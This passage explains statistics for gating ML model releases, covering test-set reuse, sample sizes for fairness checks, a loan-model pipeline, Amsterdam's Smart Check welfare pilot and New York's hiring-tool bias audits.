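Suppose that a team tests a model on N random examples and counts 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average is the measured accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average is too high by more than ε:

P(measured − true > ε) ≤ e^(−2Nε²)

The inequality holds for any true accuracy, as long as the examples are independent. To keep the chance below δ, the team sets the right-hand side equal to δ and solves for N:

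N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With a tolerance of 0.01 and a reliability of 0.9999 (δ = 0.0001), N is 9.21/0.0002, or about 46,000 labelled examples. Halving the tolerance quadruples this number. Making δ ten times smaller adds only about 11,500.

Comparing two models takes more examples than measuring one because both accuracies are uncertain. The basic version of ease.ml/ci measures each accuracy to within half the tolerance, which alone quadruples the number of examples needed.

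### Why each answer uses up the test set

A model's test set becomes less informative each time the developers learn a result, unlike an ordinary unit test, which a programmer can rerun any number of times without weakening it. Suppose a team tests 32 models, each 85% accurate, on the same 1,000 examples. If the models' errors are independent, the luckiest model will typically score about 87%. A team that keeps the models that score well is therefore partly selecting ones that happen to suit those 1,000 examples.

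If the developers never see the results, the correction is small. The system divides δ by the number of tests, H, as in the Bonferroni correction. For 32 tests, this raises N from 46,000 to about 63,000. ease.ml/ci can hide the results from the developers by accepting every model and emailing the results to someone outside the development team.

With feedback, the developers can change the next model in response to each result. One pass-or-fail answer leads to two possible next models, two answers lead to four, and H answers lead to 2^H possible histories. The system can't know which history will occur, so it makes the test set large enough for all of them by using δ/2^H:

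N = (H × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

For 32 tests, N is about 157,000, and each further answer adds about 3,500 examples. A new test set for every model would take far more, about two million examples in total.

A third option is to replace the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then the developers have seen only failures, so each step has only one possible history and the smaller correction is enough. This option suits conditions that models rarely pass, such as a ten-point gain in accuracy. With any of the options, the system raises an alarm when the test set has reached its limit, and the developers can then use the old examples for their own experiments.

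In a 2021 review of their work, Renggli and colleagues named the worst-case assumption as the method's main limitation. The calculation allows for a developer who is trying to exploit the hidden test set, and most developers probably do much less damage. But it also assumes developers see only a pass or a fail. A dashboard that shows the exact accuracy after every test reveals more information and uses up the test set faster.

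### Labelling only the changed predictions

Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels for 32 tests practical, since two to four people can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. But the basic method needs about 642,000 labels to compare two models to within one percentage point with feedback.

The system reduces this number by using the limit on d. If two models agree on 90% of inputs, any difference in their accuracy comes from the other 10%. The measured difference then varies much less from sample to sample, so a sharper formula, Bennett's inequality, reduces the requirement to about 67,000.

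The team can also run both models on unlabelled inputs and label only those on which the models disagree. Renggli and colleagues calculate that a single test then takes 2,188 labels per new model, about three hours' work at five seconds per label. By the same formula, a pool of examples that has to last for 32 tests with feedback needs about 6,800 labels per model.

ease.ml/ci was tested on eight successive models that a team had entered in a competition to recognise emotions in text. The basic method would have needed 44,268 labelled examples, but the improved one worked with the 5,509 available. Under each of three conditions, the system ended up with the seventh model rather than the eighth. The eighth did better on the team's own validation data but was less accurate on the test set.

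These savings depend on labels that a person can produce on demand. A bank has to wait months or years to find out whether a borrower repays, so it can't get more loan outcomes when a test needs them.

### Extending the method to groups

ease.ml/ci measures only accuracy and changed predictions, and in 2021 its developers still considered fairness and robustness an open problem. The same approach does work for simple rates, though, such as the share of applicants in each group that a loan model approves.

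Suppose a bank tests 200 people from each of two groups and blocks the model if the approval rates differ by more than 5 percentage points. The model's true approval rate is 30% in both groups. The measured gap then has a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7/200 + 0.3 × 0.7/200) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 points. Chance produces a gap of more than 5 points about 28% of the time, so the gate would block more than a quarter of such fair models. It would also pass about 14% of models with true approval rates of 25% and 35%.

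The 95% confidence interval around the measured gap is about ±9 points. Narrowing it to ±5 points takes

N = 1.96² × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 645 people per group

Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the gap gives N = ln(2/δ)/ε², or about 1,480 examples per group. This number is larger because the guarantee holds whatever the true rates are.

Approval rates need no labels, so the bank can measure them on recent applications whose outcomes it doesn't yet know. Error rates are harder to measure. The false positive rate, for example, depends only on applicants who don't repay. If one applicant in five doesn't repay, the bank needs about 3,200 labelled applicants per group to get 645 who don't.

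Medical data often fall well short of such numbers. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit method for clinical risk models, estimates that a test with 8,000 patients per group would detect a true 5-point gap in error rates 73% of the time. All 78 subgroups in its benchmark were smaller, with a median of 308 patients. The smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

### Pass, fail or not enough evidence

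A gate can compare the gap's whole confidence interval with the limit, instead of only the measured gap. The model passes if the interval lies entirely within 5 points of zero and fails if it lies entirely outside that range. Otherwise, the result is "not enough evidence". The table shows how often a gate with a 95% interval would give each result.

| People per group | True approval rates | Pass | Fail | Not enough evidence |
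|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30% and 30% | 0% | under 1% | over 99% |
| 200 | 25% and 35% | 0% | 19% | 81% |
| 645 | 30% and 30% | about 0% | about 0% | about 100% |
| 645 | 25% and 35% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,770 | 30% and 30% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 1,770 | 25% and 35% | 0% | 90% | 10% |

With 645 people per group, the interval is as wide as the limit allows, so the model could pass only if the measured gap were almost exactly zero. For a fair model to have an 80% chance of passing, the test set needs about 1,770 people per group. If one group is much larger, the chance of passing depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. In the loan service's test set, with 500 minority applicants and 9,500 others, a fair model would pass about a third of the time. A larger test set with the same proportions and about 930 minority applicants would raise this to 80%.

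The third outcome is useful because forcing unclear results into a pass or a fail causes harm. If the gate counts them as failures, it blocks many sound models, and the team will learn to work around it. If it counts them as passes, the groups with the fewest people in the data get the least protection.

Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit from the group's size and the overall rejection rate. For example, if a model rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a group by chance one time in 16, so even that result isn't significant at the 5% level. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a planted 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when a size setting was 5, and in about 95% when it was 120. The paper recommends calling such groups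 unresolved and reporting their size, the raw gap and the smallest gap the test could have detected. The team can then collect more data, combine related groups or look for other evidence of harm, such as how the model uses each field.

Tests of AI agents need a third outcome too, because an agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of trials. After 50 trials, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 100 trials, but after 200 the lower end is just above 85% and the agent passes.

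The team can save trials with a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each trial and stops once it is strong enough in either direction. In Bhardwaj's example, this takes about half as many trials on average as a fixed-length test. The stopping rule has to account for the repeated checks, which rerunning an ordinary test until it passes does not do.

Google took a different view when it built a service that checks changes to its live systems. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, explain that the service compares a small part of the system that has the change with a part that doesn't, then returns a plain pass or fail. They deliberately left out confidence scores, because every tool that received one would need its own rule for acting on it. (The service can also return "none", but only when a breakdown prevents it from reaching a verdict.)

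This makes sense for a change that engineers can reverse within minutes and that millions of requests will test. But a loan model affects people for years, and evidence about small groups arrives slowly. Software can also handle a third outcome just as easily if each outcome has a fixed consequence. Argo Rollouts, a widely available release tool, continues after a successful analysis, aborts after a failed one and pauses after an inconclusive one, according to its *Analysis & Progressive Delivery*. Kayenta, an open-source tool from Google and Netflix, can send a release to a person for approval, according to Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*.

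### Ten checks at once

A real gate will test several groups and several kinds of altered input. If ten independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A gate that blocks on any alarm would therefore stop a sound model 40% of the time. Testing each check at the 0.5% level reduces that rate to about 5%. Bhardwaj uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which gives the same protection but misses slightly fewer real problems.

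Correcting for multiple checks doesn't fix a test that is unreliable for small groups. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates an audit of 26 groups and compares four tests, all with a standard correction. Two still flagged far too many groups at the sample sizes used.

If a model must pass all ten checks, extra checks don't make a false pass more likely, because an unacceptable model still has to get past at least one check that should have stopped it. But they do make it harder for a sound model to pass. A sound model with an 80% chance of passing each check passes all ten only about 11% of the time. Raising its chance of passing all ten to 80% takes about 3,000 people per group instead of 1,770. A team should therefore choose a short list of checks that can block a release, and report its other measurements without a verdict.

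### A pipeline for the loan service

If the bank from the earlier examples combines its checks, it should set the limits before training starts so that nobody can choose them to suit a particular model.

| Step | What must be true | If the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the artefact | The file's hash (checksum) and the supplier's signature match the record | Block |
| Functional tests | All five tests pass | Block |
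| Accuracy | At least 85% overall, and at most 1 point below the live model | Add labelled applications |
| Groups | At least 85% accuracy in each listed group, and approval rates within 5 points | Add applications or restrict the release |
| Robustness | Decisions hold up under a fixed set of harmless changes to the form | Add altered applications |
| Backdoor | Provenance checks and a scan of the weights raise no alarm | Security staff investigate |
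| Human review | A named reviewer approves the evidence | Keep the old model |
| Limited release | Results on live applications stay within the limits | Stay at the current stage |
| Monitoring | Approval gaps, error rates and input data stay within the limits | Investigate |

The first step is to freeze the artefact so that every later result refers to the same file. It needs to include both the code that prepares the application data and the score above which the bank approves a loan. Changing that cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 can alter the approval gap even if the model's weights stay the same.

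The functional tests come next because they take seconds and a model that doesn't load can't go through the others. The accuracy check comes before the group checks for a similar reason. The backdoor check may involve a long search for a trigger, so it makes sense to run it only on models that have passed everything else. If the bank doesn't trust the supplier, it should run every step up to that point on an isolated machine.

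The 5-point limit on approval rates is a policy choice, and a bank that cares more about equal error rates would write a different condition. The human reviewer should question such choices as well as the results. The reviewer can also look for problems that a statistical test misses, such as a field that stands in for ethnicity or labels distorted by past lending decisions.

### Who may override the gate

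Nobody should be able to override the first two steps. If the hash doesn't match, the test results are for a different file, and a failed functional test takes little work to fix. For the other steps, the bank needs a named person who can approve exceptions for each kind of risk. For instance, the head of lending could accept a small loss of accuracy, while the compliance department would have to approve a release after a failed group check, and the head of security would have to approve one after a backdoor alarm.

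The people who built the model should not be able to approve an exception for it. Renggli and colleagues similarly distinguish the team that supplies the test set from the team that trains the models, though they allow the same people to do both. Each exception should apply to one artefact and expire on a set date, so that it does not become the new limit for later releases.

Retries need a limit as well. If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing each time the bank tests it on a new sample, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Retries were also a weakness of Google's service, which learned what was normal for each system. A user who kept retrying a dangerous change could eventually make the service treat it as normal. Davidovič and Beyer thought this risk would shrink as users came to trust the service and investigated failures instead of retrying.

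*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes recording, for each gate decision, the metric, its value and limit, the decision and reasons, the time, the hashes of the evidence files, and the signer's identity. The paper gives no test results for this proposal, but the list is sensible. The bank should add the confidence interval, the number of people in each group, and how many times it has used the test set. For an override, it should also record who asked for it, who approved it, and what would cause the bank to withdraw the model.

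The pipeline should also block a model when a record is missing, so that a team can't skip a check by not uploading its result. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes several proposed systems that work this way.

### Limited release, monitoring and rollback

The bank can begin with a shadow test, in which the new model scores live applications but the old model still makes the decisions. It can then let the new model decide a small share of applications and gradually increase that share.

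Releasing a model to a small share of applicants provides little evidence about small groups. If the bank receives 1,000 applications a day and 5% come from the minority, a shadow test on all of them reaches 930 minority applicants in about 19 days. A release to 5% of applicants would take about a year to reach that many. Even tests that don't divide users into groups need a lot of traffic. Uber once calculated that ruling out a 3% drop in a typical metric with 90% confidence took about 18,000 users.

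Release tools also need the right measurements. In one example from Argo Rollouts, the tool moves another 20% of traffic to the new version every ten minutes, and returns all traffic to the old version if the success rate falls below 95% three times. "Success" here means the server answered without an internal error. The biased loan model would pass, because an unfair rejection is still a valid response.

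Monitoring also has the problem of multiple checks, because it repeats them over time. A weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Nirujan and colleagues report that frequent alarms with no clear meaning lead some teams to ignore or disable their monitoring.

Judging each week separately can also miss a small but lasting problem. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates fairness metrics for each period and raises an alert when the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. The paper offers a monitor that adds up small excesses instead. For an allowed gap of 5 points, the running total after week t would be

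C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + gap_t − 5)

If the measured gap is 7 points every week, the total rises by 2 each week and reaches an alarm level of 10 after five weeks. With 350 minority applicants a week, each week's interval is about ±5 points, so no single week would be conclusive.

The bank keeps the previous artefact ready to run and tests the rollback in advance. Switching back stops further harm but doesn't undo decisions already made. If the bank stores the artefact's hash with every decision, it can find the people the faulty model rejected and reconsider their applications. A retrained replacement has to go through the whole gate again, which uses up more of the test set.

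### Evidence from working pipelines

Most published evidence comes from prototypes. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of responsible-AI controls in machine-learning pipelines and found that few tested the controls over long periods in real use. One study in the review examined 85 open-source projects that already used software libraries for purposes such as fairness or privacy, and even their developers rarely logged fairness measures or results by group. The review also found that it was often unclear who was responsible for setting and maintaining the controls. The reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies qualified, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set.

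Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a pipeline that was in daily use in October 2025. The platform runs more than 400 machine-learning applications and makes over 15 million predictions a second at peak. Shadow tests covered over 75% of critical online uses. New models start with a small share of traffic, and the platform automatically restores the old version if error rates, response times or processor use exceed their limits.

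This shows that shadow tests, staged releases and automatic rollback can work at very large scale. It provides no evidence about fairness gates, because Uber listed bias detection among its future plans. Uber also reports that it now finds problems within hours, whereas they once lasted for days, but it gives no figures for how many the system catches or misses.

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, built a fairness gate for models that predict heart disease. It blocks a model if the positive prediction rate, true positive rate or false positive rate differs between men and women by more than 0.05. The researchers report that giving some training examples more weight reduced the gap in positive prediction rates from 0.31 to 0.04, while accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. They conclude that automated fairness gates can work in production.

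Their main dataset had only 303 patients, and a fifth of them, about 61, were set aside for validation. Even if half of those were women, a single patient would change a group's rate by more than 3 points. If the model made positive predictions for about half the patients, the confidence interval on the gap would be roughly ±25 points, and a perfectly fair model would fail the gate about 70% of the time. A measured gap of 0.04 is therefore very weak evidence about whether the true gap is below 0.05.

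The figures are also hard to reconcile. The original model had identical error rates for men and women but a 31-point gap in positive predictions, which is possible only if heart disease was at least 31 points more common in one sex in the data. An 86% accurate model with nearly equal error rates should still show much of this gap, unless the disease was very rare or very common overall. Yet Hossain and colleagues report a gap of only 4 points in positive predictions and at most 3 points in error rates. If the disease rates do differ this much, Hardt and colleagues' objection to demographic parity applies here too.

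The evidence from production is also thin. The 30 days of drift data were simulated. In the three monitoring cycles that the paper describes as production, the gap in positive predictions was 0.07. Hossain and colleagues treat this as compliant, although it exceeds both the gate's limit of 0.05 and the maximum production gap of 0.05 reported in the abstract.

A second dataset, with 70,000 records, tests the measurements better. A fifth of it is 14,000 people, enough for an interval of about ±2 points. One model's gap of 2.1 points would pass even if the gate compared the whole interval with the limit. But the models trained on this dataset met the limits without any correction, so the gate had nothing to block. The paper does show that a team can build such a gate from common tools and that the fairness audit adds only 41 seconds to each run.

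## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a fairness-tested model in a live pilot

In 2023, a model Amsterdam had built passed a fairness test, and the city then tried it on real welfare applications. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, mostly different groups from those it had wrongly flagged in its first test. The city stopped the project that November.

Few governments have disclosed as much about a test of this kind. The city gave its code and documents to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, who published their investigation in June 2025. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*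 describes the method and its weaknesses. The city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results, and the journalists had to trust the totals, although these largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators if something looks wrong. The investigators may ask for bank statements, call the applicant in for a meeting or visit the applicant's home, which can delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Pulitzer Center's republication of the MIT Technology Review article.

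The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of them, and treat groups more equally than caseworkers did. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the stated aim was to protect people from debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

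Officials also had the Dutch childcare benefits scandal in mind. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk profiles, and resigned over the affair in 2021.

After Smart Check flagged an application, one employee checked whether it really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the application, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register. The first employee would therefore have dismissed some wrong flags before any investigation.

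### Training cases, features and model

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether a case had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was partly a matter of interpretation. The cases also differed from ordinary applications because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious. More than half were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened.

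Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as obvious stand-ins for them such as postcodes. This helps only up to a point, because every possible feature correlates to some degree with a protected attribute, as Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) point out in the Dutch law journal article *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*.

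The city chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine, which works out a separate score for each feature and adds them up:

total = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

The model turned this total into a risk score between 0 and 1 and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Staff could see how much each feature had contributed. But the training procedure produced the functions f₁ to f₁₅ using complex statistics, and Meuwese and colleagues doubt that an applicant could understand a flag well enough to challenge it. They also found no explanation of why the city needed machine learning, when simple written rules would have been easier to explain.

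### Sharing out the wrong flags

Lighthouse Reports calculated several fairness measures for the original model, before any correction:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
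| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city faced the same sort of choice as the two sides in the COMPAS dispute. It chose the false positive share (second row) because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the last measure reflected the efficiency of the predictions more than harm to vulnerable groups.

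The false positive share is an unusual choice because it counts everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. It is related to the false positive rate in the third row by

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The figures in the table imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would have met the city's definition. Yet applicants whose applications were in order would have had a 28% chance of being flagged if they were Dutch and a 37% chance if they were not. In ordinary use the difference nearly disappears. With base rates of 5% and 7%, both chances would be about 16%.

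### The first test and the correction

In May 2022, the city ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

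The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training examples, changing how much each one counted. Among cases worth investigating, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. It did the opposite among the other cases.

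An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the training set has 100 Western cases, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western cases, 60 of them investigation-worthy. A model trained on these will tend to give higher scores to anything that goes with a non-Western nationality. A standard formula gives each example the weight

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both

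For Western investigation-worthy cases, the weight is (0.5 × 0.5)/0.2, or 1.25, so the 40 cases count as 50. The 60 non-Western ones get a weight of 0.83 and also count as 50. After the same adjustment to the remaining cases, investigation-worthy cases make up half of each group's total weight, and nationality alone no longer predicts the label. The method doesn't change the labels, and it balances only the groups someone chose to include.

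It worked in testing, where the false positive share was now almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, told the journalists, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

Other measures got worse. The gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. One would expect this, because flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often and the correction shifted more flags to them. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed, but that is too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

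The journalists also found that full-time parents, whom the original model wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared worse after the correction. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

### What happened in the pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023. It started in April according to the city's accounts, and in June according to the journalists' methodology. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often.

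| | Original model, in testing | Reweighted model, in testing | Reweighted model, in the pilot | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch | Dutch |
| Sex | Men, by 14% | Men, about as before | Women, by 22% | Women |

The percentages are relative. If the model wrongly flagged 9% of men, for example, it wrongly flagged 11% of women.

Smart Check was also supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but the journalists found that it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at identifying applications that warranted investigation. The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, a municipal research site. It reports that in the final evaluation the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

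The journalists' version is better supported, because they describe the totals behind it and the city's page gives no figures. But their accounts disagree about what the model was compared with. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so no direct comparison was possible. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any comparison has to use caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different. The pilot therefore gives only moderate evidence that Smart Check didn't find more cases than caseworkers, and no good evidence that it did.

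The city's entry in the Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot claims that it treats groups more equally than staff do and judges applications better.

Both accounts agree on why the project ended. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, decided against the extension in late November 2023, and later told the city council that it would have been very difficult for him to justify a pilot with enormous bias. The council agreed to end the project in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

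### Why the results changed

The excess of flags has a fairly simple explanation. A model trained on data in which half the cases are investigation-worthy gives scores that suit such data. For a population with a different base rate, the odds need adjusting:

real odds = odds from the score × (real base odds / training base odds)

A score of 0.56, the threshold, means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If half the training cases were worth investigating but only 7% of live applicants were, the real odds at that score are 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or about 0.096. An applicant at the threshold would then have had only about a 9% chance of needing an investigation. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, as Lighthouse Reports notes, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

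Overcorrection could explain the result on nationality. The team adjusted the model until it treated nationalities equally on one set of applications, and the same adjustment may have been too strong for the people who applied in 2023. Overcorrection doesn't explain the result on sex well, because the team never corrected for sex, and the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often when the city tested it before the pilot. Something that changed between the test and the pilot must have contributed.

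The applicants may have changed, since the test applications were at least a year old by then. The labels may have changed too. An application counts as "wrongly flagged" when an official looks at it and disagrees with the model, and officials handling live cases may judge differently from experts re-examining old ones. In the pilot, the model's errors had the same pattern as the caseworkers' errors. This could be a coincidence, or applications from women and Dutch nationals may more often look suspicious but turn out to be in order, whoever screens them first.

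Past investigations could have distorted the original model in a similar way. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds than non-Dutch applicants, investigators would have found no problem in more of the Dutch cases in the training data, and the model would have learned to underestimate the risk of Dutch applicants. This would be consistent with both the caseworkers' bias and the original model's opposite bias, though nobody has shown that it happened. Sennay Ghebreab, whose AI lab at the University of Amsterdam the city consulted, warned of the more familiar danger that the model would learn caseworkers' mistakes about an ethnic group.

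Chance is also a plausible explanation. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of everyone. A 22% relative difference between women and men would then be a gap of 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5 points. A gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly a fifth of the time. If wrong flags were rarer, the evidence would be weaker. The change from test to pilot is even less certain than the pilot result, because the test results had their own sampling error.

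The pilot undermines the earlier conclusion that the corrected model was fair, but it doesn't establish that the model was biased against women. Saying more would require a larger sample.

### Objections that no metric could answer

The city had presented its plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. In March 2022, two months before the main bias test, the council advised the city to stop. It objected to variables such as age, which the team removed. It also argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, that there was too little transparency and democratic control, and that processing everyone's data this way was "disproportionate" when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. A better fairness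 score would not have resolved these last three objections.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its AI systems, warned that reweighting by nationality might leave, say, women with a migration background worse off, and that fixing this could harm a still smaller group, without anyone noticing. With 1,600 applications, the city could hardly have checked such small groups. More basically, he questioned whether a government should use past data to judge what its citizens will do. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts similarly argues for dealing with the causes of discrimination instead of adding "some optimization on top".

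Officials and some outside experts thought these critics were comparing the model with an ideal. Someone has to screen applications, and the city's own analysis had found bias in how caseworkers did it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said of the decision to stop, "It's a bit like no decision." Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers.

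This is a good argument for testing caseworkers but a weaker one for using Smart Check. A measured process is preferable to an unmeasured one if the results are good, and in the pilot they weren't. The council's members also never defended the existing system. When the journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination by caseworkers, she replied that the council had always said it existed.

The proportionality objection is harder to settle. Caseworkers already read every application, so the model didn't subject more people to screening. But it applied one set of rules to everybody, so a mistake in those rules could affect more people. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association also feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". How much risk to accept to prevent some overpayments is a political question. City council member Elisabeth IJmker complained that councillors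 learned of the project only in March 2023, years after it began.

### A failed gate or a successful pilot?

The bias test, used as a behavioural gate, passed a model that the city could not defend a few months later. The team had corrected the model for nationality and then treated equal results on nationality as a pass, even though men still received more wrong flags. The test also used old applications and kept a threshold that suited the training data.

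The pilot, on the other hand, served its purpose. The city measured the results, found they were poor, and withdrew the model before making it permanent. A shadow test on current applications would soon have shown, at less risk to applicants, that the model flagged too many people. That test alone would not have shown whether the model was fair, because someone has to check an application to know whether flagging it was wrong.

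The rule for stopping was less satisfactory. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the alderman ended the project because it could not meet with certainty the condition of preventing unintended discrimination. No finite sample can provide certainty, and caseworkers would not meet that condition either. At the pilot's pace, the 12 extra months the team wanted would have brought in roughly 4,000 to 6,000 applications, enough to cut the statistical uncertainty by a little under half, but would have exposed those applicants to a possibly biased model.

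A random sample would have given cleaner evidence. Meuwese and colleagues report that an expert committee reviewing Rotterdam's welfare algorithm recommended combining algorithmic selection with manual selection and random checks. Random checks reveal cases that both the model and the caseworkers miss, and they produce training labels that don't depend on earlier suspicions. But they also mean investigating people nobody suspects, the great majority of whom, in Amsterdam, would have done nothing wrong.

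Caseworkers have since gone back to screening applications by the old method. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

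## Hiring tools: New York's bias audits and tests of language models

Amsterdam tested Smart Check for bias voluntarily, but New York City's Local Law 144 has required some employers to commission bias audits since enforcement began in July 2023. Employers can't use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year, and employers must publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

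### Which tools, auditors and data

The law applies to tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to employers that rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as an interview can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply. The law covers early screening even if a person makes the final decision, but it doesn't cover searches for people who haven't applied.

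Auditors don't count as independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers, the city doesn't approve auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer remains responsible for making sure the audit took place.

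The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records from the tool's real use. If there is too little for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP hasn't defined statistical significance for this purpose or set any requirements for test data. Auditors are not allowed to infer applicants' sex or race, for example from their names.

Several employers may also pool their records, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide an unfair employer, as in this invented example:

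| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 500 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 300 of 500 (60%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 1.38 |

Employer A selects women half as often as men, yet the tool appears to favour women when the employers' figures are pooled. This is Simpson's paradox, and it occurs here because most of the women applied to the employer that selects a larger share of its applicants.

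### How auditors calculate an impact ratio

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio is then

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

For tools that give scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor calculates separate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. The auditor can leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the group's numbers and explain why it was left out.

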